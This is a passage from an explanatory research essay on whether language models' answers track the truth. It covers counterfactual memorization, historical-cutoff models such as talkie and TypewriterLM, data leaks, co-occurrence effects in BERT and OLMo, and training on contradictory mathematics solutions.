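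The score covers the wording of a whole document, so it is poor evidence about any particular belief. If the church page has 300 tokens and the height is one of them, learning the height adds only about 0.003 to the score.

### What one text teaches about another

The second measure in the same paper, counterfactual influence, is more useful here. It tests the models on a different text, x′, from the one that the researcher leaves out:

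infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′), where x is in S] − E[M(A(S), x′), where x is not in S]

Memorization is the special case in which x′ is x. If x′ were instead a single sentence such as "The tower is 41 metres tall", the measure would come close to testing whether the model's belief about the tower depends on the page.

Zhang and colleagues measured influence on news articles that they had held back from training. For most of these, no single training article made a noticeable difference. The largest effects came from articles that were nearly the same as the one in the test:

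| Training article and test article | Influence |
|---|---|
| The same report on archaeologists in an Israeli cave, at two web addresses | 0.378 |
| Almost the same report on a book by Benedict XVI, on two websites | 0.121 |
| Two slightly different versions of a report on an ice-hockey game | 0.067 |
| Two outlets' separate reports on a recall of turkey meat | 0.036 |

When the influence was below 0.02, the researchers could see no relation between the articles. In these examples, influence falls as the wording diverges, even though each pair reports the same thing. The models may have learnt particular sentences but little about the turkey recall itself. But other training articles about the recall could also have taught the models the same information, which would lower the influence of each one.

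The paper attributes most of the influence it found to shared wording. It conjectures that larger models would show influence between documents that share information but no phrases, and proposes testing this with old and new versions of the same Wikipedia article. That experiment would be a much better test of belief, because a model that only remembers phrases would fail it.

Nobody is likely to train a model with many billions of weights 400 times, so recent work looks for estimates that would be practical for larger models. *TRAP* (2026) points out that two models are enough for an unbiased estimate. One model trains on a random half of the corpus and the other on the remaining half. The estimate is the difference in how well they predict a document that only the first trained on. Over many such splits, the average difference equals the document's counterfactual memorization for subsets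 that contain half the corpus.

Comparing just one pair of models gives a noisy estimate. Suppose the accuracy of individual models on a document varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error from one pair is then σ√2, or about 1.41σ. With 100 IN models and 300 OUT models, it is σ√(1/100 + 1/300), or about 0.12σ, roughly twelve times smaller. A single pair might be enough for an average over thousands of documents, but it would be unreliable for one case like the church tower.

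*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an approximation that needs no retraining. It compares the model's error on a training text with its error on similarly frequent texts that were not in the training data. This saves a lot of computation, but the comparison is only fair if the other texts are about as hard to predict as the training text would have been if the model had not trained on it. Newer measures, such as the one in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), still start from the original definition.

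### Facts with a thousand witnesses

This would reveal little about a model's belief in a widely stated fact, such as that the Bundestag sits in Berlin. If k documents in the corpus state a fact, the chance that a random quarter of the corpus contains none of them is 0.75^k. With one such document, about 300 of the 400 models are trained without the fact. With ten, the number falls to about 23, and with twenty, to about one. For a fact stated in a hundred documents, 400 models are far too few to expect even one trained without it.

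Removing a single report of the Bundestag's move leaves all the others in place, so the model's answer stays the same and the report's influence is close to zero. The answer can still depend on the reports together. Zhang and colleagues designed their measure to give low scores in such cases because they wanted to filter out common knowledge, such as that Paris is a city in France, and find what a model had taken from individual documents.

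To learn whether the answer depends on the reports, a researcher has to remove them all together.

### Absent text and contrary text

If the researcher removes everything about Germany's parliament from the corpus, the remaining text is what we would expect from a world in which nobody wrote about the Bundestag. If Bonn had won the vote, people would still write about the Bundestag constantly, but they would place it in Bonn. The answers of a model trained on the first kind of text are therefore a poor guide to those of a model trained on the second.

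One hypothetical model repeats the location given in reports about an institution, and guesses the country's largest city if it has read none. A second model names the largest city for any institution it has read about, and gives no answer for the others.

| | Actual text | Text with parliament left out | Text of the Bonn world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that repeats reports | Berlin | Berlin | Bonn |
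| Model that names the largest city | Berlin | No answer | Berlin |

In the deletion experiment, the model that names the largest city looks better because it stops giving its answer when the evidence is removed. But its belief is insensitive, since it still answers "Berlin" when parliament sits in Bonn. The model that repeats reports keeps its answer after the deletion, yet its belief is sensitive because it doesn't answer "Berlin" when parliament sits in Bonn.

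For the large class of claims that some event took place, removing the relevant text leaves roughly the corpus that would exist if the claim were false. If the company had not recalled any turkey, there would have been no reports of a recall, and hardly anyone would have written that there wasn't one. This doesn't hold for claims about where a parliament sits, because every parliament has to sit somewhere, and if it sat in a different place, people would have written about that place instead.

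### When the answer survives

Sometimes a model still gives the right answer after the researcher has removed the text that states it. The researcher should first check for a missed copy. If there is none, the model either inferred the answer from other text or guessed it.

A model could still infer that the Bundestag is in Berlin, for example from restaurant reviews that mention members of parliament. An answer based on those reviews can be sensitive to the truth, because if the Bundestag were in Bonn, its members would be eating elsewhere. A guess based on the fact that parliaments are usually in big cities is not sensitive in this way, because it would be the same even if the Bundestag were in Bonn.

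To test whether the model inferred the answer from the restaurant reviews or guessed it, a researcher can remove the reviews too and see whether the model still gives the same answer. The researcher can also ask about similar cases in which the obvious guess is wrong. If the model places Australia's parliament in Sydney, it was probably guessing about Germany's too.

A model can guess better than chance even when the relevant text is missing. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained models on classical Chinese text from before 1840 and tested them on courtesy names, the additional names that educated people used in pre-modern China. When asked to pick a person's courtesy name from four options, the main model was right 35% of the time for people born in 1840 or later, against 25% for random picking, although it should have read nothing about them. A smaller model whose corpus excluded all books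 labelled as later than 1644 still scored 33%. Liu explains that courtesy names are related to given names, so a model can beat chance without knowing anything about the person. Anyone who runs a deletion experiment with a multiple-choice test therefore needs to know how often a model could guess correctly from such clues.

### Everything after a date

Finding every document that bears on a fact takes a lot of work. Excluding everything written after a certain date is simpler, at least in principle, and removes all direct reports and passing mentions of later events.

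Historians have their own reasons to want such models. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 knows about the war that followed, and that a modern language model has the same hindsight. They think no prompt can fully remove it, so they trained Ranke-4B, a family of models, from scratch on text from before fixed dates. According to Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, the family was trained on 80 billion tokens and has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. In a forum thread that iamwil (2025) opened about the project, Göttlich explained that the team discards documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date if a document has several. During training, the team checks that the model learns facts from before the cutoff and none from after it.

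A family of models with different training cutoffs is particularly useful for testing whether models track the truth, because researchers can ask each model the same question. When asked about Germany's form of government, the 1913 model should describe a monarchy and the 1946 model should not.

The largest of these models is talkie, which *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes as a "vintage" language model. It has 13 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the models in the memorization experiments, and it learnt from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The team also trained a modern twin with the same architecture and amount of computing, but on text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests of knowledge, but the gap shrank by roughly half when the team dropped questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930.

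The missing years therefore account for about half of the difference. The other half is harder to interpret. The two models did about equally well at understanding language and handling numbers, so talkie isn't worse at everything. But the twins' corpora differ in more than their dates. Old books cover different subjects, and computers have to transcribe them from scans. In a controlled comparison, text from ordinary transcription software gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some of talkie's ignorance may come from transcription errors, such as "Emerald Cit4" for "Emerald City" in its copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

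To test more closely how well these models answer questions about events before and after their cutoffs, Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. They asked it and several other models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. A strict pass required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while a relaxed pass required only the information.

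| Model | Cutoff | Passes on earlier events, strict (relaxed) | Passes on later events, strict (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before fine-tuning | 1930 | 2.9% (8.8%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM, best chat version on the strict test | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |

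The chat version of talkie gives the clearest result. It could describe about a third of the events that people had written about before its cutoff, and by the strict standard none of the 1,025 that came later. The other models' failures on later events are less informative, because they did almost as badly on the earlier ones. Both versions of talkie learnt from the same historical corpus, but the one without fine-tuning could describe only 2.9% of the earlier events. Evidently the questions failed to elicit much of what it had learnt, so a missing answer is weak evidence that the information is missing from the weights.

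The zeros are also hard to interpret. Each question described an event and asked whether the model knew about it. One model might say it had never heard of the New Deal, while another might accept the New Deal as real and make up the details, and both would fail. The difference matters for sensitivity, because only the first model avoids believing in an event that, as far as its text goes, hasn't happened. Modern chatbots make things up in this way fairly often. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that some of them name a cautious cutoff date and then make up events from long after their training ended.

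Later releases apply the method to other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) uses 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and Liu's corpus consists of 12,262 Chinese books. Other models have modern cutoffs and are meant for testing forecasts. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes one such family, ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The Bundestag moved in 1999, so researchers could easily ask successive versions where it meets, although even the earliest version's training data may mention the planned move.

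### Leaks

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. Roosevelt took office in 1933, more than two years after the cutoff. The report shows this answer under the 13-billion-weight model's name, but its text attributes the knowledge to an earlier version with 7 billion weights. The larger model also has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

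This answer seems to come from a few stray 1930s documents in the training data rather than from a guess. A well-read person in 1930 might have named Roosevelt, already governor of New York, as a future president, but nobody could have known the names of the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. The answer's errors suggest that the model saw few documents about these events. It dates both laws to 1935, though Congress passed them in 1933, and has Roosevelt leaving office in 1937, eight years early. Specific details like the names of the laws are usually the best way to distinguish a leak from a guess or an inference.

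Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to likely sources. The model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after its cutoff, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Their main source of books dates every volume of a journal or series to the year the series began. All volumes of an annual report on American mineral resources that started in 1882 were therefore dated 1882, including one that mentioned the new republic. The Civil Rights Act got in the same way, through the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

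Liu had even less information for dating texts, because the Chinese collections carry no publication dates. An early attempt dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. The surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, is also the name of a dynasty that ended in 557, so this method dated his collected works to the sixth century. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, it correctly gave the next one, which began in 1851. After Liu re-dated the books, the first character of that name fell from first to 203rd among the model's predictions.

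Even the repaired corpus contains some later material, including at least four whole books that appear to date from after 1840. None of Liu's tests on the finished model detects this material. A model may learn too little from a few sentences about an event for a test to detect, but perhaps enough to change an answer that the researcher wants to call an inference.

Modern text can also enter a model through fine-tuning. Levine and colleagues built their example conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they used the modern model Claude to grade talkie's answers, and they concede that this shapes talkie's behaviour. Luo and colleagues instead restricted answers to words from a passage written before 1913 and a short list of function words.

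### Putting the text back

The most convincing evidence that such models depend on the missing text comes from an experiment in which Liu restored some of it. Liu trained two models of 294 million weights by the same procedure, one on the corpus that ends in 1840 and the other on the same corpus plus 34.3 million characters of later material, mostly court records up to the end of the empire. The added text made the corpus only 2.7% larger.

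Liu then measured both models' surprise at two year-by-year histories that were in neither model's training data. Surprise here is the same negative logarithm used as the error in training. For each decade, Liu divided the surprise of the model trained without the later records by that of the model trained with them. A ratio of 1 means that the later records made no difference.

| Decade of the events | Surprise without the later records ÷ surprise with them |
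|---|---|
| Every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s | 0.99 to 1.02 |
| 1820s | 1.07 |
| 1830s | 1.09 |
| 1840s onwards | 1.10 to 1.20 |

The added court records begin in the 1820s, because the chronicle of the emperor who reigned from 1821 to 1850 was only compiled in 1856. Adding them made a difference for the decades they cover and almost none for the 450 years before. An earlier build provided a second test, because the records for 1821 to 1861 had accidentally dropped out of its training data. Compared with the complete model, the model from that build had 5 to 10% higher measured surprise for events of the 1820s to 1850s, and about the same for events of every other decade.

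The records contain most of the corpus's information on those decades, so this comes close to a test without the relevant text, which deleting a single document can't provide. But surprise is only an indirect measure of belief. The later histories draw on the court records, often word for word, so the model trained on the records may have recognised official phrases without learning what happened.

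### Not yet true and not yet discovered

The anachronistic questions that Levine and colleagues removed involve two kinds of fact that matter very differently for sensitivity. Some facts became true only after 1930, while others were already true then but not yet known.

"Moscow is the capital of Russia" was false in 1913, when the capital was St Petersburg, and became true in 1918. Text from before the change is in one respect better than any corpus a researcher could invent, because people wrote it honestly when the claim was false. Writers of the period also call St Petersburg the capital, so the text contradicts the claim rather than just omitting it. A model that names Moscow after training on modern text and St Petersburg after training on text from before 1913 has passed a test very like the one in condition 3. A crude model that named whichever Russian city came up most often might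 fail it.

Changing the cutoff date still alters far more than one fact. Almost everything people write about has changed since 1913, so a different answer can't be traced to one part of the text. Comparing a cutoff shortly before 1918 with one shortly after would be cleaner. Events that hadn't happened yet are an easier test, because old text doesn't mention them, and a model trained on no text about the New Deal has little basis for saying it happened.

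Predictions make the test harder to pass. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about a second world war, replied that there would be none because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It also mentioned possible flashpoints, such as the rivalry between China and Japan. The model was reasoning from text written by 1930, and its main prediction was wrong. If it had predicted the war, that would have been an inference, not evidence that later text had leaked into its training data. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) uses models with strict cutoffs to measure how much of the future people could have forecast from earlier text.

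A fact can also be missing from the training data because nobody has discovered it yet. The Lascaux cave paintings existed in 1930, but nobody reported them until 1940, so a model with a 1930 cutoff doesn't believe that they exist. This can't count as a correct response to a false claim, because the claim that they exist was true. If the cave had been bare, everything written before 1931 would have been the same, and so would the model's output. The model misses a truth, so the case bears on adherence.

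An undiscovered fact can still leave traces in old text. For years before Neptune was identified in 1846, astronomers recorded that Uranus was not quite where it should be, and some inferred that another planet was pulling on it. Without that planet, their records would have been different. If a model with a training cutoff of 1840 inferred from those records that there was a planet beyond Uranus, its belief would depend on the planet, even though its training text contained no statement that the planet was there.

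## Do answers follow what sentences say or which words occur together?

If a researcher removes every report of the Bundestag's move from the training data and the model stops answering "Berlin", its answer must have depended on those reports. But this removes both the statements that parliament sits in Berlin and thousands of places where the words "Bundestag" and "Berlin" appear close together. The model could have learnt its answer from either.

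A model could also answer correctly by relying on co-occurrence, giving the name that appears most often near the subject of the question or with the question's phrasing, regardless of what the sentences say. This wouldn't require the model to keep an actual tally. Training rewards anything that makes the next word easier to predict, and it is easier to learn that two names go together than to learn how they are related.

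### When counting gives the right answer

A model that names the city that appears most often near "Germany" would still answer "Berlin" in the Bonn world, while one that relies on the word "Bundestag" would probably switch to "Bonn".

| Words in the same sentence | Actual text | Text of the Bonn world |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Berlin | 900,000 | 800,000 |
| Germany and Bonn | 100,000 | 200,000 |
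| Bundestag and Berlin | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Bundestag and Bonn | 40,000 | 100,000 |

Some of these sentences would name the other city if Bonn had won, and the rest would stay as they are. Call the number that would change f, and the numbers that would stay the same b(Berlin) and b(Bonn). A model that counts will change its answer only if

b(Bonn) + f > b(Berlin)

For "Germany", f is 100,000. Berlin keeps 800,000 sentences that have nothing to do with where parliament sits, and Bonn has only 100,000, so the answer stays Berlin. For "Bundestag", f is 60,000. Berlin keeps only 30,000 unchanged sentences and Bonn keeps 40,000, so the answer changes. Counting therefore gives a true but insensitive answer when the right name appears so often for other reasons that it would have the highest count anyway.

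A model that names the city most often mentioned with a country will be wrong when that city is not the capital. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, cite earlier findings that models name Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" so often.

### Estimating what an altered corpus would do

Elazar and colleagues estimated how much this happens. They did not retrain any model on altered text. All 32 of their models were BERT-like, meaning that they fill a gap in a sentence using the words on both sides. The models behind today's chatbots are far larger and write one word after another.

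The test questions were sentences with a gap, such as "Paris is the capital of ___". Each came from a known fact with a subject (Paris), a relation (being the capital of) and an object (France). The models could choose only among objects of the right kind. Elazar and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how a model fills the gap:

- **Exact match.** The model has stored that very sentence and supplies the missing word. It is then likely to fail if someone words the question differently.
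- **Pattern and object.** The model gives the object that most often appears with the phrasing, whoever or whatever the subject is. If "France" is the commonest ending for "is the capital of", Ankara is the capital of France.
- **Subject and object.** The model gives the object that most often shares a sentence with the subject, whatever the phrasing. In the training text, the place that most often appeared with Barack Obama was Chicago, so a model of this kind would say that Obama was born there.

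France is both the right answer for Paris and the country most often mentioned with it, so checking how often the models' answers agree with each hypothesis can't by itself show which one is correct. The researchers therefore used their causal graph, in which facts about the world influence both which names appear together and which sentences people write. A standard procedure uses such a graph to identify which other quantities could create a misleading correlation and so need adjusting for.

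For the subject-and-object hypothesis, the quantity to adjust for is the raw number of sentences that the two names share. With o for the object and c for a band of counts, the formula is

P(model answers o | do(o is the top companion)) = Σ P(model answers o | o is the top companion, count in band c) × P(count in band c)

where the sum runs over the bands. The "do" marks a situation that somebody brings about, here by altering the text, as opposed to one that a researcher merely comes across. The effect is the difference between this probability and the same sum for objects that are not the top companion.

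In an invented example with only two bands, 60% of cases have low counts and 40% have high counts. In the low band, the model answers with the top companion 15% of the time and with a runner-up 5% of the time. In the high band the figures are 50% and 20%. Then

top companion: (0.6 × 0.15) + (0.4 × 0.50) = 0.29

runner-up: (0.6 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0.20) = 0.11

and the effect is 18 percentage points. Suppose that there are equal numbers of top companions and runners-up, but 70% of the top companions are in the high band and only 10% of the runners-up. A comparison that ignored the bands would then put the effect at 33 points, because it would credit being the top companion with some of the effect of being common.

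The real calculation uses five bands, from at most one shared sentence to more than a thousand. It compares each top companion with the next most common object for the same subject and phrasing. To test whether models ignore the phrasing, the researchers also wrote 194 "anti-patterns", which take the same kind of answer but express a different relation. One anti-pattern for "is located in" is "is located next to the border with".

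### What the BERT-like models did

The effects, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Models | Exact match | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 further training runs of BERT-base, average | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.2 to 6.3 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 14.0 to 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

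In every model except RoBERTa, the strongest influence on the answer was which object occurred most often with the subject. Making an object the most frequent one raised the chance that BERT-base would answer with it by 18.5 points on average. A hypothetical model that always answered correctly scored 0.2 on this measure, so the effect isn't a by-product of correct answers that happen to be common. Untrained models with random weights also scored close to zero.

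The averages combine relations with very different effects. Across the 25 runs of BERT-base, the subject-and-object effect was 57.6 points for capitals and 57.7 for manufacturers, but 1.9 for places of birth and close to zero for occupations. A small effect doesn't have to mean the model learnt the facts properly, since it may not have retained them at all.

All these figures assume that the researchers observed everything that influences both the counts and the predictions. They call this assumption strong and untestable, and they left calculating how far a hidden influence could shift the results for later work. The bands are also coarse. "Paris" shares 31,535 sentences with "France" and 3,042 with "Germany", yet both pairs belong to the top band, so the adjustment treats them as equally common. The anti-pattern results are ambiguous. Given "Paris is not the capital of ___", the model still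 answered "France". It may have relied on co-occurrence, but a model that had learnt the fact could also give this answer if it mishandled the word "not".

### Models that write

Researchers can now do some of the retraining that Elazar and colleagues had to avoid. The developers of OLMo 2, a family of generative models, publish its training text and copies of the models saved at many points during training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) started from one of these copies, altered the next batch of text, and trained on it. They then tested the retrained model on the facts that the original model had first got right at the end of that batch.

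Replacing the documents that contained both the subject and the object of a fact, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the batch, made the model learn fewer of the facts. Even so, its accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above that of always giving the most common answer for each relation. The model no longer learnt the facts when every document that mentioned either the subject or the object was replaced, but this changed between 17% and 44% of the batch. Moving documents that contained both into an earlier batch made the model learn the facts sooner.

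So documents containing both names help, but they don't account for everything the model learns. Some of the rest may come from earlier batches, which the researchers did not change. The experiment also can't separate the effect of what the documents say from the effect of the names occurring together, because a document that contains both names may also state the fact. The researchers found that only a fraction of these documents could be used to answer the question.

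Frequency in training text still strongly predicts which facts a model can recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Across 16 of the models, model size and the topic's frequency in training text together explained 60% of the variation in recall, and within single model families they explained 74 to 94%. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similarly strong relationship between frequency and recall in OLMo from early in training. But *LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of people and things instead of matching strings of letters, concludes that frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns and forgets.

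None of this shows that the models are taking a shortcut. People also remember best what they have read most often, and those memories may still be true. Co-occurrence may even help a model represent a relation. According to *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), models represent some relations with a single linear formula that maps each subject to its object, such as a country to its currency. How closely a relation fits this form correlates at 0.82 with how often its subjects and objects appear together, and less strongly with how often either appears overall.

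Questions that compare two things are better at distinguishing knowledge from shortcuts, because few texts state the answer outright. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. Ranking the rivers by the model's own figures gave the right answer considerably more often than asking the model to compare them directly, so the models often failed to use information they had.

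The researchers then balanced the questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. For each cue, they divided the model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one, so a ratio of 1 means the cue had no influence. The order of the two names mattered most, with a ratio of almost 2 in one small model. Popularity had a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.25. Co-occurrence, which they measured by how closely a name is associated with words like "longest", was weakest at about 1.05 to 1.15. In the largest models, the ratio for the model's own figures reached about 1.5. Models with 32 billion weights relied more on their figures when those figures were more accurate, but models with 7 or 8 billion did not. Models of every size used their figures more when they wrote out their reasoning first.

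Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tested how models answered the same kind of question at different points in training. Early on, models chose whichever name they had seen more often. Later they chose by position in the question, and some eventually compared the values. When comparing countries by area, OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights never reached that last stage. The 13-billion model reached it after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. To test whether the training text was responsible, the researchers trained small models on text that mentioned all countries about equally often. This weakened the early preference for familiar names, and the models learnt the task sooner. In small models trained on the usual uneven text, the preference shrank but never fully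 disappeared.

The finding about BERT only partly holds for current models. They still learn common facts more easily and lean towards familiar names, but the larger ones can also use what they have learnt when a shortcut would lead to a different answer. They can sometimes combine facts that few people would have written about together. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The answer is radon, and probably few sentences mention both Tesla and radon. Without writing out any reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones.

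This ability may not extend to every fact a model has learnt. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on invented people. The models could give someone's birthday or closest friend with 97% accuracy, but could work out the birthday of someone's closest friend only for people who had appeared in combined facts of this kind during training.

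### Stating a fact without pairing the names

A researcher can also write text that implies a fact without making the right name occur more often with the subject than the wrong names do. One passage by Zhang, Li and Wu states that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and that the capital of France is coloured green. "Paris" occurs with "France" no more often than "London" or "Rome" does here, so a reader can work out the capital only by connecting the two uses of "green".

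The actual experiment used invented countries and cities, each city famous for a real animal such as the lion, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned some copies of the same models on plain statements, each worded in ten ways, and other copies on colour-style passages. Here are the accuracies for LLaMA 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights.

| Question | After plain statements | After indirect passages |
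|---|---|---|
| Which animal is this city famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same, as multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for this animal? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which animal is this country's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The two copies are indistinguishable on the direct question. A further test compares the probability each copy assigns to "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". The copy trained on plain statements assigned about the same probability in both places, as we would expect if it had learnt only that the words occur together. The copy trained on indirect passages assigned different probabilities.

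Resetting parts of the model to their earlier values showed that the two kinds of learning were largely in different places. Repeating plain statements depended mainly on the middle layers, while reasoning with a fact depended on the lowest third. A model can therefore learn a fact as more than a word association. However, these were twenty pairs of facts added to finished models, and most writing about capitals is plain statements. With real facts recently added to Wikipedia, the advantage on multi-step questions was smaller, at 74.6% against 61.3%.

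The clues also don't have to appear in the same passage. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work by Treutlein and colleagues in which models inferred an unstated value from hints scattered across their training text.

### Co-occurrence as evidence

Elazar and colleagues take the effects they found as a sign that the models generalise poorly, but it doesn't always follow that the models' answers don't track the truth. In their calculation, the place that shares the most sentences with Obama changes while his birthplace stays the same. A model whose answer follows the count will then get his birthplace wrong, which is a failure of adherence. Sensitivity is about what happens when the fact changes, and a model that follows the counts will be sensitive if the counts follow the fact.

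Capitals and manufacturers had almost the same effect, but a model that counts which words occur together would have beliefs that are sensitive to the truth about manufacturers and not about capitals. If Honda had made a car that Toyota actually made, reviewers would have put the car's name beside "Honda", and the model would have changed its answer. If France had moved its capital to Lyon, Paris would still be in France and would still share more sentences with "France" than with any other country, so the model would still complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France".

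How often words occur together can reflect facts about the world. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) finds that how often two place names appear together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and that words about time follow a similar pattern. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used no language model, only lists of numbers that summarise which words appear near each other. A simple formula applied to these lists accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of places and 42 to 57% of the variation in the years when historical figures died. If a town were on another coast, people would mention it alongside different places, so an answer based only on which names occur together could still depend on where the town is.

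But a cue can be reliable across many cases without depending on the fact in any one of them. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between how often text mentions a country and the country's area, so "the more familiar country is larger" is a decent guess. It fails for France and Brazil, because the training text mentions France about three times as often although Brazil is some fifteen times larger. Even when the guess is right, it is usually insensitive to the country's actual area, because a country that lost half its desert would be in the news almost as much as before.

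The same goes for guesses about facts that the training text never states. Elazar and colleagues accept that a good model should then make an educated guess, such as Rome for the birthplace of someone called Enrico Fermi. Fermi was born in Rome, but he would have had the same name if he had been born in Turin, so a guess based on his name doesn't track where he was born, even though it is reasonable and happens to be true.

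Models are often too confident in guesses based on which words occur together. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies in which surnames predicted details such as birth city. The stronger they made the link, the more confidently the models gave false answers that fitted the surname, and the less often they responded that they didn't know when asked about people who weren't in the training data. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million. GPT-5 and three other large models were more confident when the names in the question and the answer appeared together in more Wikipedia articles, even when the answer was wrong. They also repeated these answers more consistently over ten attempts, so asking again is a poor way to tell a guess from something the model has learnt.

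## When training text contradicts itself, does the model learn the truth?

Sources disagree on whether 338 or 337 members of the Bundestag voted for Berlin in 1991. Training on these sources rewards a model for predicting both numbers. Models answer many questions correctly although their training text contains many mistakes, perhaps only because true statements are more common in it than false ones. To find out whether anything else helps, a researcher has to make the true and false answers equally common.

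### One right answer and one wrong answer

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small models from scratch only on conflicting solutions to mathematics problems. A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong worked solution. Mathematical errors can't test sensitivity, but they can show what a model does when its training text contradicts itself, and the program can list every mistake it might have made.

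The wrong solutions came in two kinds. Take the problem "Expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x", whose answer is 2x + 15.

- **Random errors.** The program makes an arbitrary slip, which might lead to 2x + 11, and makes a different slip in the next problem.
- **A consistent false rule.** The program makes the same mistake in every problem of a type. If it always expands a(b + c) as ab + c, it gets 2x + 5 here and mishandles every other bracket in the same way.

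Krestnikov measured how much probability a trained model gives to the correct solution, as a share of what it gives to all the candidates:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + Σ P(false)]

The sum runs over every wrong solution that the program could have written for the problem, about twelve on average.

Suppose the bracket problem has four possible wrong answers, 2x + 11, 2x + 13, 2x + 17 and 2x + 19, and the corpus contains only the first of these. A model has learnt that half of all solutions are wrong, but hasn't memorised which mistake goes with which problem. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.125 to each wrong answer.

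| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share against all the possible errors | 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) | 50% |
| Share against the one error in the corpus | 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125) | 80% |
| Pair accuracy | 0.5 is more than 0.125, so the correct answer wins | 100% |

This model does not favor the truth. It only reproduces the frequencies of right and wrong solutions, so its full share is 50%. If it memorized the mistake perfectly, it would assign a probability of 0.5 to 2x + 11 and 0 to the other errors, and its full share would still be 50%.

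Earlier research usually measured pair accuracy, the proportion of cases in which a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one wrong solution. By this measure, the hypothetical model appears to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones perfectly, although it has only forgotten which wrong solution it was trained on.

### Random errors and consistent ones

The results for the main corpora were as follows.

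| Weights | Random errors: full share | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: pair accuracy | Consistent false rule: full share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Only the largest models favoured the correct solution over random errors, and their preference was nine points stronger than copying the frequencies in the training text would produce. Their advantage was 27.6 and 37.4 points on the two other measures, three to four times as large.

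Small models put a lot of probability on wrong solutions even when those solutions weren't in their training data, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no wrong solutions, the largest gave the correct solution 99.7% of the probability and the smallest only 64.1%. An error of that size could hide a weak preference for the truth. On a second corpus, which didn't pair a right and a wrong solution to each problem, the largest models had almost the same share as before, 59.4%, and models with 12 million weights already had 57.6%.

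The correct solution never got more than half of the probability in the main corpora when it competed with a consistent false rule. Its share was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, its share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

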